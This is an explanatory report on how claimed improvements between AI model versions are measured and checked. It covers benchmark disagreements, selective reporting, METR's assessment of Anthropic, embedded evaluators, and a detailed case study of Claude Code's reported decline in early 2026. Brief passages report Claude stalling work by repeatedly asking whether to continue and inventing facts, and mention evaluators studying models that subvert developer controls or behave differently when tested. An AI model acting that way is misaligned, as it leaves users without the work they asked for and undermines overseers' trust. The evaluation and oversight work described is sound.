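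An outside tester has less reason to favour one company and can use the same method for all of them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares three successive Claude Opus releases and three GPT releases with the same scaffold, prompts and computing budgets. But outside testers usually have less money for repeated runs and may miss the settings that a model needs. They also depend on developers for access. The same study includes Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic had given it to AISI. AISI tested two checkpoints at different times, so a score for "Mythos Preview" is ambiguous unless the tester states which checkpoint produced it.

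### How well the scores agree

Epoch AI compared reported scores on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, with its own. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
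| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the reported scores and Epoch AI's was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Excluding Mistral's, the seven reported scores are 1.1 points above Epoch AI's on average. Mistral had published no score, so its row uses a third party's result that the company endorsed.

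The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations, but it was a lenient test. The standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so only a gap of about 4 to 6 points would have counted as significant. The test was also lenient because those standard errors include uncertainty from the choice of questions, even though both sides used the same 198. A developer could overstate a new version's score by 2 or 3 points and still pass, and many updates improve scores by no more than that.

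Developer and independent scores may agree less closely for other models from the same companies. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while 16 runs by Epoch AI averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI believes the settings differed but can't tell which ones, because developers often don't report their prompt and temperature. Anyone who compared Anthropic's figure for this model with Epoch AI's figure for an older one could mistake a 10-point difference due to method for an improvement between versions.

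GPQA-Diamond is also easy to reproduce, since the model only has to answer multiple-choice questions. Developer and independent scores have more room to differ on agent tests. CAIS ran GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-bench Pro in a plain scaffold and got a score 16 points below OpenAI's.

### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch AI published its own result for o3, about 10%, on 18 April 2025.

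The two figures are for different models. ARC Prize had tested o3 before its release and wrote that the public o3 "is a different model", tuned for chat and products. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI also said the production version was more optimised for real-world use and speed, according to a press report on BusinessGhana.

The amount of computing differed too. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, had attributed the 25% score to aggressive settings for the computing used while answering. OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's later result. ARC Prize added that every compute level OpenAI released was smaller than the one ARC Prize had tested.

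Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch's own test had 290. But this can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If nearly all of those problems were still in the larger set, an equally good model would have scored more than 15% on it, even without solving any of the added ones. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap came from the model and how much from the computing used. Finding out would require running the December model at ordinary settings, or the released model at December's settings.

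OpenAI's figure could therefore be accurate and still mislead customers, because they never got the system that produced it. A developer that announces a result months before release should also report a new result for the version it sells.

Epoch AI was not entirely independent of OpenAI either. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, and Epoch AI admits there that it had not communicated clearly enough about the relationship. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had access to many problems and solutions before it announced o3, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI kept a separate set private. The lower score in April isn't evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, because the changes in model and computing could produce the same drop. Epoch AI published that score even though OpenAI had funded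 its work and the result embarrassed OpenAI.

### Choosing what to report

A developer can mislead readers even when every score it publishes is accurate, by leaving out other scores. Suppose a new version is exactly as good as the old one on 20 independent benchmarks, and chance alone gives each score difference a standard deviation of 2 points. If the announcement shows only the five largest gains, they will average about 2.4 points, and the largest will be about 3.7. Readers can't correct for multiple comparisons if they don't know the developer ran 20 benchmarks.

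The benchmarks in launch announcements also change from one release to the next. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists which of the 56 benchmarks it studied appeared in recent launches. Of these, OpenAI reported MMLU and BBQ, a test of social bias, for GPT-5, only MMLU for GPT-5.2, and only the harder MMLU-Pro for GPT-5.4. Readers therefore couldn't use the launch results to compare GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 on any of the 56, though the two launches may have shared others.

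Companies often have good reasons to drop a test, such as the contamination that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic found in MMMU-Pro. A developer can avoid suspicion of selective reporting by running both the old and new models on the replacement test. Readers can also give more weight to benchmarks that several companies report, since any one company is less likely to have chosen them to make its own results look good. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), for example, collected the benchmarks in five release reports and kept those that appeared in at least two.

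Developers can also choose among variants of a model. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes for the better of two anonymous answers. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the score of an experimental variant of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second. Meta had tuned that variant for conversation. The version people could download was different, and it later entered the leaderboard in 32nd place. LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was customised to appeal to voters.

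*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants before the launch. It argues that a few companies gained an unfair advantage because they could test many variants, publish the best score and retract others. If 27 variants were equally good, the best score among them would be about two standard errors too high by chance.

LMArena replied that it invites all developers to submit more models, and that it isn't unfair to one company if another chooses to submit more. That is a reasonable answer about fairness, and testing which variant people prefer is a legitimate use of the site. But picking the variant with the highest score still introduces a statistical bias, and the winner's score remains too high until enough new votes outweigh the ones that made it the winner.

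Training on data from the site can also raise scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that even limited extra data improved results on ArenaHard, a separate test set built from similar questions, by up to 112% in relative terms. A higher rank may therefore show little more than that a new version is better at pleasing these voters.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Selection and access matter even more for claims about a whole series of versions, many of which the public never sees. The leading example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is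 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. That report omits the uncertainty and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

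The evidence METR could publish relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores can't be compared directly with those on the public index, according to a description titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

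*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later rise look steeper. The factor falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR considers two explanations for this difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

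With public models alone, the data could fit either a lasting acceleration or a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR did not run those models itself and had not asked to. It independently analyzed scores that Anthropic had produced, so an error in Anthropic's testing could have carried over into METR's estimate.

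METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Outsiders can examine the reasoning about the index, but they can't tell how much the redacted evidence should add to their confidence.

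METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

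### The dispute over Anthropic's August report

Brinsa reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a best estimate slightly under 2. It considered this more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That criticism is sound, because no estimate in this field is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and readers of the public version could easily have imagined a much lower number.

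The consequences for risk were less disputed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical in May, when it found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey the report relied on (METR, 2026).

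Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, responded that many of METR's conclusions in November matched his own. He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Protecting them may well be justified, but outsiders can't give METR's conclusion as much weight without seeing the evidence.

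### Embedded evaluators

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced arrangements for outside evaluators to work on their premises. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

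A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners, each with a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. The nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

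| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | An agreed set of models, data and staff for each partner |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report, and Apollo Research will publish two |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information |
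| Unreleased models | METR's November assessment drew on their scores | Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe the terms for OpenAI's partners. OpenAI can't ask Apollo Research to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

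For comparisons between versions, the restriction on internal-only models matters most. If Transluce found that an unreleased version was less honest than the one on sale, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but not the public. Outside confirmation would be especially useful for a cancelled release such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. Critics told NPR that the programme falls far short because evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and some can speak freely only with pre-approved staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Transluce also says that its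 access is not employee-like.

Even limited access of this kind can reveal more than tests of a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some serious risks arise during internal use, long before release, and that a final check can be less reliable if the model is aware of being tested. Evaluators can also use checkpoints to find when in training a behaviour changed, which they cannot learn from two finished versions.

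### What a developer has to disclose

Access for a few selected evaluators doesn't let anyone else repeat a comparison. To make a claimed change checkable, a developer has to disclose:

- which snapshot or checkpoint produced each score, and whether customers can use it
- the prompts, scaffold, tools, reasoning effort, limits and number of attempts for both versions
- the edition of the test, any items left out, and the grader
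- the result of every run on every item, with the answers where possible
- every benchmark it ran on the two versions, or a rule for choosing among them that it fixed before seeing the results
- whether it paid for the test, had the answers, or found test items in its training data
- which answers came from another model, as with Claude Fable 5's fallback

The developer also has to keep the old version available long enough for others to test it. Results for each test item are especially valuable because they allow a paired comparison, and releasing them takes almost no effort.

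Epoch AI's own practice shows that much of this is feasible. It publishes its test definitions and, for most tests, a log of every exchange with the model and how the answer was scored. Visitors have to solve a CAPTCHA first, which keeps automated programs from copying the questions into training data. The FrontierMath logs include only the public questions.

When the test items or models must stay secret, an evaluator inside the company can check a sample of past results. Suppose a developer claims progress across ten unreleased versions. The evaluator could choose 200 results at random, rerun those items on the same checkpoints with the recorded settings, and count how many results change. If clearly more change than in a null test, the developer's records or settings are unreliable. If not, readers have a reason to trust scores they can't reproduce.

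## A full case: did Claude Code get worse in early 2026?

Between January and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. They couldn't see Anthropic's internal data, so they relied on a daily benchmark, one team's session logs and a public leaderboard. On 23 April Anthropic published an explanation that confirmed part of what they suspected.

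### A four-point drop in January

MarginLab runs a public tracker that gives Claude Code 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro every day. It tests the product itself, which was then running Claude Opus 4.5. In late January the tracker showed a success rate of 54% over 655 runs in 30 days, compared with a baseline of 58%, and users shared this as a statistically significant decline.

One day's score means little, because a score from 50 runs has a standard error of 7 points. Over 655 runs, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/655), or about 1.9 points. The 4-point drop is about 2.1 standard errors, with a *p*-value of about 0.04.

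This calculation treats the 58% baseline as exact. If the baseline came from a similar number of runs, it is about as noisy as the new score. The standard error of the difference is then 2.7 points, so the drop is about 1.5 standard errors and the *p*-value is about 0.14. The 95% interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9.

Both calculations also assume 655 independent runs, but these amount to about 13 passes through the same 50 tasks. If the baseline used those tasks too, a paired test would have less noise. For example, if half of the variance comes from differences in task difficulty, the standard error falls from 2.7 to 1.9 points, and the drop is again about 2.1 standard errors. That result would apply only to those 50 tasks.

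Shared daily conditions have the opposite effect. All the runs on one day use much the same release of Claude Code and the same servers. If two runs on the same day have a correlation of only 0.02, the variance roughly doubles (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98), so a drop of 1.5 standard errors becomes a drop of about 1.

The tracker also updated daily and reported results by day, week and month. People shared the monthly figure when it looked significant, so a *p*-value of 0.04 is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test planned in advance.

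In the online discussion where Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team replied to the findings, a SWE-bench co-author recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which is 30 to 60 times as many runs as the tracker's 50 a day. The tracker's developer said even those 50 would have cost about $100 to $150 a day at API prices.

Shihipar confirmed that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the scaffold on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. Whether a three-day fault could lower a 30-day average by 4 points depends on how many of the runs fell on those days:

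- If MarginLab spread the 655 runs evenly over 30 days, a tenth of them fell on the three bad days. The score on those days would have had to drop by 40 points, to 18%.
- If it completed all 50 tasks on each bad day, 150 of the 655 runs came from them. A drop of about 17 points, to roughly 41%, would be enough.

With 150 runs, even the smaller drop would be more than four standard errors, so it should stand out in the daily results. Recalculating the average without those days would show how much of the decline came from them.

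The tracker's January results were a reason to investigate, but they didn't establish a month-long decline. Another commenter pointed out that if Anthropic were sometimes substituting a weaker model, the score should jump between two levels, and suggested also running Sonnet 4.5 to show where the lower level would be.

### What the session logs measured

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in chipmaker AMD's AI group, filed a complaint on GitHub. She called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates" in the title, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*.

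Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer. One analysis used 6,852 of these session files from 30 January to 1 April, containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives a long version of the analysis, with the same headline figures. Claude analysed the logs and wrote the text.

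The main finding was that Claude Code read fewer files for each edit it made. The weekly figures can be set beside the changes in the product that both sides acknowledged at the time:

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Change in the product |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 starts to decide for itself how long to think (9 February) |
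| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered to medium (3 or 4 March) |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Text of the model's thinking fully hidden (12 March) |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% in the period up to 12 February to 33.7% between 8 and 23 March. The later period included nearly 15,000 edits, so random variation between individual edits can't explain such a large change. The logs are good evidence that Claude Code behaved differently in these projects.

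They are much weaker evidence of why. The 72 edits to unread files in the early period made up 6.2% of its total, so that period had only about 1,160 edits. Its first days also came before Opus 4.6, so the comparison includes a change of model.

The work changed too. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March this grew to five to more than ten sessions at a time across ten projects. More than a quarter of March's requests came from subagents, which other agents start to do part of a job. If a subagent read a file and the main agent edited it, the analysis may have counted that as an edit without a prior read.

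Some of the other measures also have problems. A program that looked for phrases such as "should I continue?" caught Claude trying to stop work 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user wrote the program in response to those incidents, so the zero before 8 March isn't a measurement unless someone also ran the program on the older sessions. According to the analysis, requests to the model also rose 80-fold from February to March, but February's count is almost certainly incomplete. It has 1,498 requests for 5,608 user prompts, and a prompt normally causes at least one request.

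### Anthropic's objection

The analysis attributed the decline to reduced thinking. It estimated that the median length of the model's thinking fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month, a drop of 67%. According to VentureBeat, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Anthropic had only hidden the thinking from the interface and that this did not affect how much the model thought.

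That reply explains why the text disappeared in March, but not the earlier drop, because the logs still contained all the thinking text until 4 March. For later sessions, benvanik estimated the length of each block of thinking from the length of the signature attached to it. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.971 in 7,146 blocks with visible text.

Shihipar later raised an objection that could also apply to February. He wrote that changes to the summaries of Claude's thinking had affected how some users measured that thinking. If the visible text was a summary, shorter text may only mean a shorter summary. Anthropic could have settled this by publishing the number of thinking tokens, a figure requested in the analysis.

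Cherny also named two real changes. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to think at each step. In early March, Anthropic had lowered the default effort to medium. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) claims that no release notes mentioned the changes, but Cherny pointed to a changelog entry and a dialog that users saw when they opened Claude Code.

The lower default does not explain Laurenzo's data well. Most of the fall in reads per edit came before March, and Laurenzo replied that her team had already been using maximum effort. The estimated thinking length also hardly changed during March, rising from about 560 characters in the first days to 600 after the middle of the month.

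A later experiment suggests that effort affects this ratio only slightly. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 110 tasks in Claude Code at different effort levels. At xhigh effort it made 27.1 exploration and read actions and 8.3 file changes per run, or 3.3 reads per change. At medium effort it made 17.8 and 6.1, or 2.9 reads per change. Lower effort had a much larger effect on checking. The agent inspected its changes after the last edit in 66.8% of runs at xhigh and 24.1% at medium. Opus 4.6 may have responded differently, but lower effort could well have made the product worse without much changing the measure Laurenzo emphasised.

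Adaptive thinking fits the timing better. Cherny, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, reported on five transcripts from another user whose requests had all used high effort. Claude had done no reasoning in the steps where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the steps with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but another still got poor results.

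The five transcripts show that changing the default effort was not the only plausible cause, and that Anthropic knew this by early April. They can't show how often something went wrong, since they were chosen because something did.

The 67% figure was an estimate of the change in the length of the thinking text. A developer's viral post on 7 April presented it as a measurement of how much "dumber" Claude had become, according to VentureBeat, but the logs contained no test of how many tasks Claude could solve.

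At about the same time, the MarginLab tracker showed no significant decline and listed the status as "Nominal". This didn't refute the complaints, because a pass rate can stay the same while an agent needs more corrections or takes longer. A 50-task test that runs each task in one go is also unlike weeks of supervised work on a large project.

### BridgeBench

On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench tests, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its hallucination test and from second to tenth place. The test measures how often models make false claims about code. BridgeMind called the drop proof that Anthropic had "nerfed", or deliberately weakened, the model.

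Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, noticed that the first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both, Opus 4.6 fell from 87.6% to 85.4%. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, quotes Calcraft calling the comparison "incredibly bad science" and attributing most of the small difference to one fabrication in a test without repeated runs.

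If each task has the same weight, the 24 added tasks must have averaged about 64%:

(30 × 68.3 − 6 × 85.4)/24 ≈ 64.0

So the added tasks were much harder for the model than the original six, and they account for nearly all of the 15-point fall. However, the first run contained only those six tasks, so its published score on them should have been 83.3% rather than 87.6%. BridgeMind may have weighted the questions differently in the two calculations.

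Evan-dong reports in *Opus 4.6 Hallucination Rate Hit 33%* that the full test has 175 questions. Six typical tasks would therefore have about 35, so one extra wrong answer would lower the score by almost 3 points. This fits Calcraft's explanation of the 2.2-point drop.

The comparison gives no good evidence of a decline, but it can't rule one out. Even if the 35 questions are independent, the unpaired standard error of the difference is about 8 points. BridgeMind could have learned much more by running all 30 tasks several times in the first week and again in the second.

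### Three faults that Anthropic confirmed

In mid-April the dispute was still unresolved. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentions the theory that users had grown used to Claude and noticed its flaws more. Both were possible, but the evidence available then was not enough to test either.

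Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

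As with the infrastructure bugs of 2025, each change affected different users at different times, so the overall pattern looked random.

**Default effort.** Anthropic already knew from its tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results in most tasks but was much faster. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Anthropic accepted the loss of quality and made medium the default. Most users kept that default even after the company made the setting more visible. Anthropic later called the decision "the wrong tradeoff".

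**Discarded reasoning.** Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break:

1. After an hour without activity, the servers no longer hold a saved copy of the conversation and have to process it again.
2. Claude Code was supposed to remove old reasoning once at that point, so that there was less to process.
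3. Because of the bug, it removed the old reasoning again at every later turn and kept only the most recent block.
4. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task could disappear.

Claude then continued without a record of why it had chosen its approach, and became forgetful and repetitive. The repeated removal also kept the servers from reusing saved text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster.

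The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displays thinking and hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

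Idle sessions aren't rare for some users, though Anthropic called them a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) says he had 11 such sessions open and probably spends more time in old sessions than in new ones. A benchmark that starts every task in a fresh session would never trigger the bug, however many tasks it had.

**Length limits.** Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

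The 3% drop is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not publish the number of items, runs or evaluations, and the worst result out of many can be partly chance. A similar drop in two models makes chance less likely, though the models are closely related and were presumably given the same test. Withdrawing the instruction was still sensible, since doing so had little downside compared with the harm it might be causing. MarginLab's tracker could not have shown whether the drop was real, because in four days it would collect only 200 runs, with a standard error of about 3.5 points.

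Ordinary software tests are poorly suited to finding problems like these. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that the developers of Qwen Code CLI, another coding agent, had more than 300 automated tests, but none measured how well the agent solved representative coding tasks, so releases with substantial declines in quality passed. Anthropic ran such evaluations, but they didn't cover the affected conditions well enough. It has promised to test every change to the system prompt on each model, introduce risky changes gradually and have more staff use the public version.

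### What the explanation leaves open

The post-mortem is strong evidence that Claude Code got worse for some users, because Anthropic had to admit mistakes that angered its customers and gave specific dates and mechanisms. But the three causes it named don't fit all the earlier evidence.

The reasoning bug began on 26 March, after most of the change in Laurenzo's logs, and the length limits began after the logs ended. If her team was using maximum effort throughout, the lower default did not affect it either, and the February decline must have had another cause, such as the new model, adaptive thinking or the change in how the team worked. Cherny had described steps in which the model did no reasoning, but the post-mortem does not list them.

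By Anthropic's dates, none of the three faults was active when BridgeMind announced its result on 12 April. The first date is in some doubt, because the changelog entry for 7 April lists high effort as restored for business customers and people who pay per request, and VentureBeat's account of the entry does not mention individual subscribers.

The size of the decline is also unknown. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions the reasoning bug affected. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 47% drop in code quality measured by the security company TrustedSec, but gives no sample size or test conditions. It also cites tests by Veracode, another security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, Opus 4.1 in 51% and Sonnet 4.5 in 50%. The Veracode results are nearly identical and come from different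 models, so they don't show that Claude Code declined in March.

None of this evidence shows that Anthropic degraded the model's weights. Less thinking, missing reasoning and a stricter prompt can all make the same model perform worse. In principle, outsiders could check those changes by running old and new releases of Claude Code on the same tasks with the same model, if they could get the old releases. A server-side change could still affect the result.

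Several other statements rest on Anthropic's word: that the weights did not change, that the API and the servers that generate answers were unaffected, and that a shortage of computing power did not cause the lower default. The statement about the API applies only to other software that calls the models directly, because people who used Claude Code with an API key also got the lower default. Regular API tests with a fixed scaffold, started before March, could have provided independent evidence of whether the model service changed.

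The company's denial is plausible because the scaffold faults explain many of the complaints without any change to the weights. But the denial is weaker evidence than the company's admission of those faults, since a denial does Anthropic no harm and outsiders can't inspect the weights to check it.

| Claim | Evidence | Main flaw | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code declined by 4 points over a month in January | MarginLab: 54% of 655 runs, against a baseline of 58% | Uncertain baseline, shared daily conditions and repeated looks | Not established, though Anthropic confirmed a three-day fault |
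| Claude Code read less before editing in February and March | Laurenzo's logs: from 6.6 to 2.0 files read per edit | Small early sample, new model and different workload | True of these projects, but the cause is uncertain |
| Claude became 67% "dumber" | Estimated length of its thinking text | Text length does not measure ability | Unsupported |
| Opus 4.6 fell from 83.3% to 68.3% on hallucinations | BridgeBench's two runs | 6 tasks in the first run and 30 in the second | Unsupported, with only a 2.2-point drop on the shared tasks |
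| The product got worse for some users in March and April | Anthropic's dates, mechanisms and admission of three faults | Few numbers, and no share of users affected | Well supported, but the size is unknown |
| Anthropic degraded the weights | Complaints about the product | Changes in the scaffold can cause the same symptoms | No good evidence, but the denial rests on Anthropic's word |
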